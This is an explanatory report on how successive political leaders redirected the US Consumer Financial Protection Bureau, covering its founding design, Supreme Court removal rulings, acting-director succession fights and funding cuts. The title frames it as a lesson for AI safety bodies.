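# How the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was redirected by new political leaders, and what that means for AI safety bodies

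## What the CFPB does and how Congress tried to protect it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US agency that regulates how companies sell mortgages, credit cards, bank accounts and other financial products to households. Congress created it in July 2010 through Title X of the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and the bureau opened on 21 July 2011. It has authority over banks, credit unions and many nonbank companies, such as payday lenders, mortgage servicers and debt collectors.

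The legislators who created the CFPB expected it to face opposition, so they gave it its own funding and a director whom the president could not freely dismiss. Hardly any other agency had both protections. New leaders still slowed its work in 2017 and 2018, and others who arrived in 2025 came close to dismantling it, even though the 2010 law that created it remained in force. This report uses "redirection" to mean that new leaders change what an agency does without a repeal of the law that created it. The CFPB's experience is relevant to AI safety bodies, the government organisations that test advanced AI systems or study or regulate their risks, because some of them also depend on political support that an election could remove.

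### From toasters to mortgages

The idea for the bureau came from *Unsafe at Any Rate*, a 2007 essay in the journal *Democracy* by Elizabeth Warren, then a professor at Harvard Law School and later a US senator. Warren compared credit with household appliances. Nobody in America can buy a toaster that has a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, she wrote, but a family could refinance its home with a mortgage that had the same chance of putting them on the street. Credit card companies, unlike shops, could also raise the price after the sale. One large issuer's contract spent 47 lines on how it would calculate interest and then let the company change any of it at any time. Card contracts had grown from about a page in the early 1980s to more than 30 pages, so telling customers to read the small print would not solve the problem. *Making Credit Safer* (Bar-Gill and Warren, 2008) developed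 the argument in an academic paper. It argued that lawyers analysed loans as contracts, when regulators should have been inspecting them as products, the way they inspect car seats and drugs.

Warren also criticised the regulators. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision each had some power over abusive lending, but their main job was to keep banks sound, and they watched bank profits more closely than what happened to customers. Jurisdiction also depended on the lender's legal form rather than the loan. In 2005, by Warren's figures, regulated banks and thrifts issued 23 percent of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with a higher risk of default). Bank holding companies, under different oversight, issued another 25 percent, and firms with no federal supervisor issued the remaining 52 percent. Regulators knew that a lender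 that disliked its regulator could reorganise under another one. Warren proposed a single body for consumer credit, a Financial Product Safety Commission modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

The mortgage collapse made Congress willing to consider the proposal. *Commissioning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Cuaresma, 2019), a law article by a former attorney at the bureau, explains that lenders had little reason to ask whether borrowers could repay because they could package the loans into securities and sell them to Wall Street. About half of subprime borrowers in 2005 and 2006 supplied little or no proof of income. As house prices fell from 2006, borrowers came to owe more than their homes were worth. Defaults and foreclosures followed, and the foreclosures pushed prices down further. Bank regulators had believed that tougher enforcement of existing laws and the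 industry's own discipline would be enough.

In its report on the reform bill, the Senate Banking Committee concluded that those regulators' neglect of consumer protection "helped bring the financial system down", a line that *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2011) quoted in support of the new agency. Title X therefore moved most of the bank regulators' consumer powers into a new bureau with no other job.

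### Rules, examinations, cases and complaints

The bureau writes rules that bind every company in a market. A 2017 rule, for example, required lenders to stop trying to withdraw money from a borrower's bank account after two attempts in a row failed for lack of funds, unless the borrower consented.

In supervision, the bureau's examiners review a company's books and conduct, mostly in confidence and without a lawsuit, and press it to correct any problems they find. The bureau examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets. As Cuaresma notes, it also set up the first federal programme for examining nonbanks, such as payday lenders and independent mortgage companies.

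An enforcement action is a public case, in court or before the agency itself, in which the bureau alleges that a company broke the law. By March 2019, more than 200 such cases had brought consumers over $12 billion in payments and forgiven debts, according to a count that Cuaresma cites. In 2024 the bureau found that Navy Federal, a credit union for service members, veterans and their families, had charged overdraft fees to members whose accounts held enough money. It ordered Navy Federal to refund $80.2 million and fined it $15 million, according to *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, from the newsletter Popular Information. The bureau's new leaders cancelled the refund order in July 2025.

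Anyone can also file a complaint about a bank or lender. The bureau began taking credit card complaints on the day it opened and mortgage complaints that December. It forwards each complaint to the company and tracks the reply. Since 2012, it has published details of more than four million complaints in a public database. Lenders have long lobbied to make the database private. Consumer groups want it public because, they argue, companies settle complaints faster when others can read them.

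### The protections of 2010

An agency like the CFPB answers to political principals, the elected officials and their appointees who direct it. These are chiefly the president, the agency's own head and Congress. Insulation means the legal features that limit some of those principals' control over the agency. Congress gave the CFPB a great deal of insulation, and the U.S. Code's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2011) preserves much of the original wording of those provisions.

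Congress put the bureau under a single director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for a five-year term. The president could remove the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause protection. A president therefore could not lawfully dismiss a director over a policy disagreement, such as for being too hard on lenders. Because five years is longer than a presidential term, most directors would serve at some point under a president who had not chosen them. A director whose term ran out could stay until a successor took over, so a stalled nomination would not leave the bureau without a head. The Supreme Court struck down the removal restriction in 2020.

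The drafters of Title X funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve, up to a yearly cap, so that it would not have to ask Congress for its budget every year, as most agencies do. Those requests give legislators who dislike an agency a regular chance to cut its budget or attach conditions. In 2007, Warren had described the lending industry's influence on Congress. By her count, the industry had given $133 million to national campaigns in five years, and bills against abusive mortgages never got out of committee.

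Placing the bureau inside the Federal Reserve System was risky because the Fed was one of the regulators that had put banks first. The statute therefore bars the Fed's Board of Governors from intervening in the bureau's examinations and cases, from appointing, directing or removing its staff, from merging it with any part of the Fed, and from delaying its rules. The statute also lets the director send testimony and legislative proposals to Congress without any other official's approval, provided that the director labels the views as the bureau's own. The White House budget office clears such documents in advance for most agencies, so this clause kept the president's staff from editing what the bureau told Congress. The director must also offer staff at least what the Fed offers for comparable jobs, so that the bureau does not lose examiners and lawyers to regulators that pay more.

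Congress also tried to protect the bureau's work by making specific tasks mandatory. Under the 2010 law, the director "shall" set up units for research, community affairs and complaints, and offices for fair lending, financial education and members of the armed forces. The complaints unit must have a toll-free number, a website and a database, and the director "shall" report to Congress on complaints by 31 March each year. The word "shall" makes each task a legal duty, so an agency that drops one breaks the law, and a court can order the agency to perform it. The drafters could not know who would run the bureau ten years later, and they used these clauses to guard against a director who wanted it to do nothing.

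The same pages of the U.S. Code give such a director plenty of discretion. The director sets the number of employees and divides the work among them. The fair lending office must exist, but it has only the powers the director delegates to it. None of the clauses creating these offices sets a minimum staff.

The strongest protections (for-cause protection, the separate budget and the freedom to testify) therefore served whoever was director, including someone who thought the bureau did too much. Cuaresma gives the example of Kathy Kraninger, President Trump's appointee, who ranked the bureau's tools in a speech in April 2019. She put education first, then rules and guidance, then supervision, and enforcement last. Cuaresma argues that without a new law, neither the president nor Congress could have made her reverse that order.

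### Why legislators bind their successors

Political scientists usually explain why politicians create agencies they cannot easily steer by looking at the enacting coalition, meaning the legislators and the president who pass a law. In two articles from the late 1980s, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that this coalition has reason to worry that the officials it empowers may drift from what it wanted, and that later majorities may want something else. The coalition cannot watch an agency forever, but it can write structure and procedure into the founding law (who heads the agency, whom it must consult, what it must publish) so that the agency's decisions keep favouring the original winners after they have left office.

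In 1989, Terry Moe paid more attention to the losers. He argued that winners who expect to lose power one day will shield an agency from everyone's control, including their own. Their opponents usually help design the agency too, because most laws need some of their votes, and they push for agencies that are weak, slow or easy to influence.

The CFPB's opponents had very little say in its design. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2010. The Senate passed the final Dodd-Frank bill by 60 votes to 39 and the House by 237 to 192, with three Republicans in favour in each. These majorities let the bill's supporters insulate the bureau heavily, but Republicans were left with almost no stake in the result and kept contesting the design after it became law.

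### The fight over the director

Republicans could limit the bureau from the start by blocking the confirmation of a director. Until it had one, the law allowed it to supervise banks but not to write new rules or examine nonbanks. In 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. Under the Senate's rules at the time, 41 senators were enough to prevent a vote.

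President Obama had put Warren in charge of setting up the bureau, but his officials concluded that she could not overcome this opposition. On 18 July 2011, according to Democracy, he chose Richard Cordray, the bureau's chief of enforcement and a former attorney general of Ohio. The bureau opened three days later without a director. On 4 January 2012 Obama installed Cordray by recess appointment, which the Constitution allows while the Senate is away, although senators were still holding brief formal sessions. The Supreme Court later held unanimously, in a case about another agency, that a president may not make appointments this way, but by then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, by 66 votes to 34 on 16 July 2013. The two-year refusal delayed his confirmation but won no change in the bureau's structure.

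Bills in the House pursued the same change. A 2013 bill from Sean Duffy, a Wisconsin Republican, would have taken the bureau out of the Federal Reserve System, replaced its director with five commissioners and made it easier for other financial regulators to set aside its rules. It would also have renamed the bureau the Financial Product Safety Commission, the name Warren had used for it in 2007. The House passed the bill in February 2014, but the Democratic-controlled Senate never considered it. In June 2017 the House passed a bill to repeal Dodd-Frank more broadly, which also did not become law. Some Democrats were unhappy with the bureau too, and 88 House Democrats once voted with Republicans to overturn its guidance on discrimination in car loans.

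Under bill text in a House Financial Services Committee report, commissioners would have served staggered five-year terms, and the president could have removed them only for cause. The bill's backers evidently accepted limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, but objected to the bureau having a single director.

The Cato Institute's *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which sets out the libertarian think tank's case against the agency, explains why having a single director mattered. A president who cannot dismiss the one person in charge of enforcing a body of law cannot control how that person enforces it, and because the term runs for five years, some presidents might never appoint a director. Congress had also given up control of the agency's funding, which is how it ordinarily restrains an agency. Together, these features let one official write the rules,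 choose whom to pursue and decide the budget without answering to anyone voters had elected.

Defenders replied that the older arrangement had harmed the country in 2008. Under it, regulators with closer ties to the banks had sacrificed consumers to short-term profits, as *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* put it. The director is also subject to checks. Companies can challenge the bureau's rules in court, because the ordinary law on administrative procedure and judicial review applies to it. A council of financial regulators can, by a two-thirds vote, set aside a rule that endangers the banking system. Other bank regulators, including the Fed, are also funded with money that Congress does not appropriate.

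Independent funding like the CFPB's was familiar in bank regulation, but few agencies were led by a single director whom the president could remove only for cause. Those few had far less power over private companies, a difference that mattered to the Supreme Court in 2020.

Cuaresma wants the bureau to stay independent but thinks Congress chose the wrong form of independence. Putting so much authority in one protected post gave each party a strong reason to fight over who held it, and policy shifted when the director changed. Republicans resisted the bureau's forceful use of its powers under Obama, and Democrats resisted its weak use of them under Trump. Companies could not predict what the law would require of them from one director to the next. She recommends a bipartisan commission whose members serve staggered terms, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. Her evidence is the history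 of a single agency, which cannot show how a commission would have fared. She also acknowledges that the partisan attacks began before the bureau existed, so its design did not start the conflict, though it may have made it worse.

### The bureau's heads since 2011

The Senate has confirmed only three directors of the bureau: Cordray, Kraninger and Rohit Chopra, whom it approved in 2021 by 50 votes to 48. Since February 2025 the bureau has had acting directors, who hold the post temporarily without Senate confirmation to it. Russell Vought reached the legal time limit for acting service on 1 August 2026, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over, according to Mondaq's *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role* (2026) and ABA Banking Journal's *Paoletta steps into temporary role of acting CFPB director* (2026).

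President Trump picked Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the CFPB, as its permanent director (Berry, 2026, *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*, 10 June). The Senate Banking Committee advanced his nomination on 17 September in a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). We had found no record of a full Senate vote by 4 December 2026.

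| Head | Role | In office | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | Special adviser, setting up the bureau | Sept 2010 – Aug 2011 | Obama |
| Raj Date | Special adviser | Aug 2011 – Jan 2012 | Obama |
| Richard Cordray | Director (recess appointment; Senate confirmation July 2013) | Jan 2012 – Nov 2017 | Obama, Trump |
| Mick Mulvaney | Acting director and White House budget director (deputy Leandra English also claimed the post) | Nov 2017 – Dec 2018 | Trump |
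| Kathy Kraninger | Director | Dec 2018 – Jan 2021 | Trump |
| Dave Uejio | Acting director | Jan 2021 – Oct 2021 | Biden |
| Rohit Chopra | Director | Oct 2021 – 1 Feb 2025 | Biden, Trump |
| Zixta Martinez | Acting director | 1 – 3 Feb 2025 | Trump |
| Scott Bessent | Acting director and Treasury secretary | 3 – 7 Feb 2025 | Trump |
| Russell Vought | Acting director and White House budget director | 7 Feb 2025 – 1 Aug 2026 | Trump |
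| Mark Paoletta | Acting director | Since 1 Aug 2026 | Trump |

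## Who gets to run the agency

Most of the 2010 protections belonged to the director, so a president who wanted to change the bureau mainly needed to replace that one person. President Trump got his first chance in November 2017, when Richard Cordray resigned as director about eight months before his term ended.

### Two acting directors

Cordray tried to choose his successor. On Friday 24 November, he promoted his chief of staff, Leandra English, to deputy director and told employees that she would become acting director when he left at midnight. That evening the president gave the job to Mick Mulvaney, who already ran the White House budget office and, as a congressman, had co-sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau. On Monday, English and Mulvaney each wrote to the staff as acting director.

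Each relied on a statute. Under Dodd-Frank, the deputy director "shall" serve as acting director "in the absence or unavailability of the Director". The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 is a general law about temporary appointments to posts that need Senate confirmation. When the holder of such a post dies, resigns or cannot do the job, the first assistant normally steps in, but the president may instead pick a senior employee of the same agency or someone the Senate has already confirmed to a different post. Mulvaney qualified because the Senate had confirmed him as budget director.

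English sued on 26 November. The two sides read the statutes like this:

| Point in dispute | English's reading | The government's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which law controls | Dodd-Frank, because it is newer and deals with this particular post | Both laws apply, and the president may choose between them |
| What "shall" means | The deputy takes over, and the president has no say until the Senate confirms a director | The deputy takes over if the president does nothing |
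| What Congress intended | An earlier House version mentioned the Vacancies Act, and Congress dropped the reference | Congress could have ruled out the Vacancies Act in plain words and did not |
| Mulvaney's other job | A member of the president's staff cannot head a bureau that Congress made independent | No statute forbids one person from holding both posts |

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, set out the government's position in an opinion on 25 November. The Vacancies Act is normally the only way to fill a post temporarily, but there is an exception where another statute names an acting officer. The office concluded that in such cases the president can still choose to use the Vacancies Act. The bureau's own top lawyer agreed and told employees to disregard English's claim.

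Barney Frank, the former congressman whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, thought English was the rightful acting director, and so did several law professors. But under her reading of the law, a departing director could appoint a deputy on the last day and leave the president with that person until the Senate confirmed someone else.

Judge Timothy Kelly, whom Trump had appointed to the federal trial court in Washington that year, refused English's emergency request on 28 November. On 10 January 2018 he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have put her in charge while the lawsuit continued. Dodd-Frank applies the general federal laws on officers to the bureau unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and Kelly did not think the deputy clause was express enough to override the Vacancies Act.

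An appeals court heard the case in April but never decided it. Trump nominated Kathy Kraninger as permanent director in June. English resigned on 9 July and dropped her suit, so the only rulings were preliminary ones from a single judge. Mulvaney ran the bureau throughout, so he would have had more than seven months in charge even if English had eventually won.

### The Supreme Court and the single director

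In 2017 the president had to wait for Cordray to leave, because the courts had not settled whether a president could dismiss the director without cause. In October 2016 a panel of the appeals court in Washington had held the for-cause protection unconstitutional, in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court. The full court reversed that decision in January 2018.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. Seila Law, a California firm that offered help with debts, had refused to hand over documents the bureau demanded. The firm argued that the bureau had no lawful power to demand anything while its director was protected from dismissal. By the time the case reached the justices, Kraninger was director, and both she and the Justice Department agreed with the firm that the protection was unconstitutional, so the Court appointed a private lawyer to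 defend the statute.

On 29 June 2020 the Court struck down the for-cause protection by five votes to four. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, who needs others to help exercise it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president can be responsible for what they do only if he can remove them. He recognised two exceptions in the Court's earlier decisions. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had let Congress protect the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the Court then saw as a balanced body of experts that did not wield executive power. A 1988 decision had allowed protection for a prosecutor appointed to investigate particular people, who was a subordinate official with narrow duties.

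The CFPB's director fitted neither exception. The director alone could write rules for a large part of the economy, bring cases and impose penalties. Roberts found very few precedents for a single agency head protected from removal, and the examples he discussed were either recent and disputed or had much less power over private citizens. He also accepted the critics' objections to the director's five-year term and the agency's separate funding.

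Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the Constitution contains no rule about removing officials and leaves Congress and the president to work out such arrangements. For most of American history, she wrote, they had done so, often giving financial regulators some independence from the White House. She also attacked the distinction between a single director and a commission. If the concern is presidential control, she argued, a single director should trouble the Court less than a commission, because a president can supervise one person more easily than five and knows whom to blame.

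That last point exposed a weakness in the majority's position. Roberts answered that the Constitution avoids concentrating power in one person, except for the president, who answers to voters. This may be a reason to distrust single directors, but it does not show that commissions are easier for a president to control. The Court later removed the inconsistency by ending the protection for commissioners as well.

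Seila Law also wanted the Court to strike down the bureau's powers altogether, but seven justices refused. Dodd-Frank has a clause that preserves the rest of the act if a court finds one provision invalid, and the bureau could plainly operate with a director the president could fire at will. Roberts saw no sign that Congress would have preferred to have no bureau. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have refused to enforce the demand for documents and left the removal clause in place.

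The bureau therefore kept its rules, staff and funding, and Kraninger re-approved most of its past actions that July to protect them from legal challenge. The president gained direct control over an agency that still had all the powers Congress gave it in 2010.

### What two presidents did with the ruling

A Republican administration had asked for the decision, but the first new president to use it was a Democrat, Joe Biden. He asked Kraninger to resign on 20 January 2021, the day of his inauguration. She left the same day with almost three years of her term remaining. Biden put a bureau official, Dave Uejio, in charge until the Senate confirmed Rohit Chopra that autumn. Trump dismissed Chopra on 1 February 2025, about 20 months before his term was due to end.

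Under the original law, Kraninger could have stayed until December 2023, and a successor promptly confirmed by the Senate would have served a five-year term until late 2028. Trump's director would have run the bureau for most of Biden's term, and Biden's director for most of Trump's second term. The bureau's supporters therefore gained control nearly three years earlier than under the original law, in 2021, but lost it almost four years earlier, in 2025.

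Nobody brought a lawsuit like English's after Trump dismissed Chopra. Chopra's deputy, Zixta Martinez, became acting director for a weekend. Trump then named Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and four days later replaced him with Russell Vought, who ran the budget office as Mulvaney had. These appointments raised a different legal doubt. The Vacancies Act covers an officer who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a dismissal counts.

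### Commissions lose their protection too

Roberts mentioned in his 2020 opinion that Congress could respond by turning the bureau into a commission. Cuaresma also recommended this, and at the time the law still allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six years after *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, and it expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it" (quoted in Texas Standard).

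The Court's reasoning again started with Article II, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. The ruling reaches well beyond the FTC. Another law firm, Sidley, describes it in *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) as covering the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Enforcing a statute is an executive task, so few regulators could claim to fall outside it.

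Roberts acknowledged that some offices Congress creates do not carry executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could keep her job while her lawsuit went on. Trump claimed to have cause for dismissing her, but the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The exception does not cover the CFPB, even though its money comes from the Federal Reserve, because *Seila Law* had already held that the CFPB's director exercises executive power.

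The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, shows how a commission under these rules can in practice come to have a single director. Its board normally has three members. Trump dismissed both Democrats in 2025, although each had years left to serve. The Republican chairman also planned to leave, so John Crews, a Treasury official, would probably run the agency as its only board member if the Senate confirmed him, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026).

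Many commissions also limit how many seats one party may hold. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for instance, the limit is three of five. But such a rule only restricts whom a president can appoint and doesn't require him to fill empty seats.

Senators can still bargain over those seats. On 1 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee voted 24–0 to advance the nominations of a Democrat and a Republican to the SEC together, a day after another committee voted 23–0 to advance a similar pair to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (The Block, *Senate panel advances Trump's SEC nominees Johnson and Levine*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, meanwhile held up a Republican nominee to the Federal Communications Commission because the White House had not paired her with a Democrat, according to Neenan's *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans' Package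 of Trump Nominees* (2026).

Converting the CFPB into a commission would no longer provide the continuity Cuaresma wanted, because staggered terms cannot preserve policy from one administration to the next if a new president can dismiss every member on the first day. Members from the president's own party might still restrain a chair, and five members would probably deliberate more than a single director.

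### The 210-day limit on acting heads

Once a president can remove any director, the Senate's power to confirm the replacement matters more. The Vacancies Act protects that power by normally limiting acting officials to 210 days from the day the post became vacant. Replacing one acting official with another does not restart the count. The limit is about 90 days longer for a vacancy in the first weeks of a new presidency.

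An acting official may stay past the limit while the Senate considers a nominee, however long that takes. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, the acting official gets another 210 days. The same applies to a second nominee, but the act provides no further extension for a third.

Mulvaney needed only one nomination to stay past his 210-day limit, which was due to end in late June 2018. A few days before that, the president nominated Kraninger, an official from Mulvaney's budget office. The Senate confirmed her by 50 votes to 49, and she took over in December. By then Mulvaney had served for more than a year without a Senate vote on his fitness for the post.

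Vought used every extension the act allowed. In February 2025 the White House nominated Jonathan McKernan, a former board member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as the first nominee of Trump's second term. It withdrew the nomination in May so he could take a Treasury job, which gave Vought 210 more days, until December. In November Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, who worked under Vought at the budget office. Vought could stay while that nomination was pending, whether or not the White House expected the Senate to confirm Levenbach.

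Vought's time ran out on 1 August 2026, 210 days after 3 January, when one session of Congress ended and the next began. The Senate usually returns unfinished nominations to the president at that point, so Levenbach's probably ended then. However, The Daily Record's *Trump's consumer finance watchdog pick pledges 'open mind'* (2026), a Reuters report, describes both early nominees as withdrawn by the White House. Trump nominated Brian Johnson on 10 June, according to Law360's *Trump Picks Bank Exec, Ex-BigLaw Partner For CFPB Director*. Because Johnson was the third nominee, his nomination could not extend Vought's time.

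The limit did remove Vought, after almost 18 months. His replacement, Paoletta, was the bureau's deputy director and, according to Berry (2026) in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, its chief legal officer. Paoletta's authority probably rests on the Dodd-Frank clause that English had invoked in 2017. The time allowed under the Vacancies Act had run out, but the Dodd-Frank clause sets no time limit. Cordray had tried to use that clause to keep the president's choice out of the bureau, and nine years later it allowed the same president to keep an ally in charge.

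### The nomination of Brian Johnson

When English resigned in 2018, Mulvaney made Johnson acting deputy director in her place. By 2026 Johnson was an executive at Capital One, a bank the bureau supervises. Industry groups welcomed his nomination as director, while Warren called him "the next hatchet man", according to Mondaq's *Brian Johnson Nominated As New CFPB Director* (2026).

At his hearing on 23 July, Johnson told senators that he did not intend to eliminate the bureau, which Vought wanted to close, and called it "a creature of statute", according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Nominee Says He Does Not Intend to Eliminate Bureau*. He thought the law that governs it needed changing. He promised an open mind about staffing, a question the administration had put on hold in court until a new director could consider it. When a senator asked which of Vought's policies he disagreed with,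 he could not think of any, The Daily Record reported. David Silberman, a former CFPB official who had worked there at the same time as Johnson, expected that he would not try to destroy the bureau but would feel obliged to carry out the president's priorities. Since a president can now dismiss a director for any reason, Johnson's own preferences may count for less than they would have before 2020.

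The other objection was to Johnson's ties to the industry. Vought had dropped enforcement actions involving Capital One and Zelle, a payment service whose owners include banks with which Johnson had professional connections. Under an ethics agreement, Johnson would give up unvested Capital One shares worth between $250,000 and $500,000 and stay out of matters concerning the bank for two years.

The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination on 17 September by 13 votes to 11. Democrats complained that he was too close to the companies he would oversee, and that the White House had turned to him only after trying to destroy the bureau, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026) noted that the Senate had little time to act before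 its midterm election recess. The Senate left for the recess without voting on him. Its last business was to confirm a labor secretary, as CBS News' *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary* reported.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's analysis *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026). Republicans keep their Senate majority only until the new Congress meets in January, and in early December they were trying to confirm 103 executive branch nominees as a package, Neenan reported. On 3 December the Senate voted 51–36 to limit debate on a resolution to consider a group of nominations together. The vote record in Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026) does not name the nominees, so it does not show whether Johnson, who still had no recorded final vote,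 is among them. Nominations still pending in January generally have to start again, according to The Block.

*Democrats Should Do What's Necessary to Stop Trump*, an opinion article in The UnPopulist, argues that Democrats should make full use of confirmation votes, because these are now the Senate's main influence over who exercises executive power. It also reports that Trump's aides already expect him to rely more on acting officials under a Democratic Senate. Confirmation votes would have limited effect at the CFPB. When Republicans refused to confirm a director in 2011, they hurt supporters of an active agency, but only because the bureau lacked some of its powers until it had its first director. If a Democratic Senate refuses to confirm Johnson, Paoletta can probably stay in charge with a director's full powers, and he too answers to the president.

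## How the agency's independent funding was reduced and withheld

The person who runs the bureau decides how much money it receives, up to a limit set by Congress. Mulvaney and Vought each requested nothing. In July 2025 Congress cut the limit by almost half.

### How the bureau gets its money

Each quarter, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors "shall transfer" to the bureau the amount that the bureau's director considers "reasonably necessary" for its work. The money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings", a phrase rarely disputed before 2024. The U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines* requires the director to consider money left over from earlier transfers. The Fed cannot change the amount unless it exceeds a yearly cap.

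The bureau can keep the money until it spends it. The appropriations committees of the House and Senate may not review the transfers, and the White House budget office may not ration the money in instalments, as it does for most agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025). The restriction on the budget office gave the bureau little protection once the same person ran both.

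The Fed earns most of its income from interest on the bonds it owns, and it normally sends what remains after its costs to the Treasury. A dollar for the bureau therefore usually means a dollar less for the Treasury, and the public pays the same as if Congress had appropriated the money. Most other financial regulators get their budgets from fees or insurance premiums paid by the companies they oversee.

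The cap is a percentage of the Fed's operating expenses in 2009, which came to $4.98 billion, adjusted for growth in pay. The percentage began at 10 in fiscal year 2011 and reached 12 in fiscal 2013 (a federal fiscal year starts the previous October). Since then the dollar amount has risen with an index of what state and local governments spend on their workers' pay and benefits. That index grew by about 38 percent between 2013 and 2025. The budget law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lowered the 12 percent to 6.5 and left the adjustment for pay alone:

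| | 2010 law (12 percent) | July 2025 law (6.5 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of $4.98 billion | $597.6 million | $323.7 million |
| Cap for fiscal 2025, after 38 percent growth in pay | $823 million | $446 million |

Vought put the new cap for fiscal 2026 at about $467 million. In fiscal 2024, under Chopra, the bureau had asked for and received $729.4 million. The Congressional Research Service noted in June 2025 that an earlier version of the budget law, which the House passed, would also have made the bureau give some of its unspent money to the Treasury.

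Republicans passed the cut through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Independent funding had spared the bureau from needing Congress to approve its budget every year, but a single vote could still shrink it. The cut will be hard to undo. A new director can reverse a predecessor's request for no funding by writing a letter, but only Congress can raise the cap. A Senate bill to restore the original percentage has not become law, and neither have bills in both chambers that would set the cap at zero.

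### A ceiling and no floor

The law limits how much a director can request but sets no minimum. Two days after Vought took over, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, pointed out that independence from Congress made sense with a director who wanted the agency to be effective, but would work very differently with one who wanted to get rid of it.

Even directors with less extreme aims had used this freedom. The bureau asked for $282 million less than the cap allowed in fiscal 2018, but only $30 million less in fiscal 2023. Its spending fell nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2019, then rose about 40 percent by 2023. The Congressional Research Service suggests that these swings may come from the director's almost complete control over the budget.

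On 17 January 2018, less than two months after he arrived, Mulvaney requested no funding for the bureau. He was the first head of the bureau to do so, according to Orrick's *CFPB succession update* (2018). His predecessors had built up an emergency reserve of $177.1 million and never used it. Mulvaney expected the bureau to spend $145 million from January to March, so the reserve would cover the quarter and leave about $32 million. ABA Banking Journal's *Mulvaney to Tap CFPB Reserve Fund for Bureau's Q2 Operating Budget* (2018) reported that he saw no legal requirement to keep a reserve, and he argued that using it would reduce the federal deficit.

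Critics suspected that the bureau's chief wanted to deprive it of money. He denied this in American Banker's *'I am not trying to starve the agency,' CFPB chief reiterates* (2018), and his later conduct fits the denial. He asked the Fed for money in each of the next three quarters, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues semi annual report* (2018). His earlier request cost the bureau most of its savings, but the bureau could still pay its bills.

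On 8 February 2025, his first full day in charge, Vought wrote to the Fed requesting $0 for the quarter from April to June (CFPB, 2025). He called the bureau's balance of $711,586,678 "excessive" and said the bureau would need no more money for the rest of the fiscal year. He relied on the same clause about leftover money that had supported Mulvaney's request. The balance was much larger than it had been under Mulvaney, and would have lasted about 11 months at the bureau's 2024 rate of spending.

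The Fed did not object. Its chief financial officer, Rendell Jones (2025), replied on 5 March, "We appreciate the notification." The law requires the Fed to pay the amount the director requests, and Vought had requested no money.

House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) objected, telling Vought that a request made within a day of his appointment looked arbitrary and therefore unlawful under the general statute on how agencies make decisions. They also suspected that he was following a recommendation to abolish the bureau in Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration.

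The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, asked whether Vought was breaking the Impoundment Control Act, the 1974 law that restricts the executive branch from withholding money Congress has provided. Paoletta answered for the bureau in July, according to Banking Dive. He argued that a finding that Vought was breaking the law would take away the director's discretion over the budget. In its letter, the CFPB (2025) also argued that the finding would create a minimum level of funding where Congress had set only a maximum.

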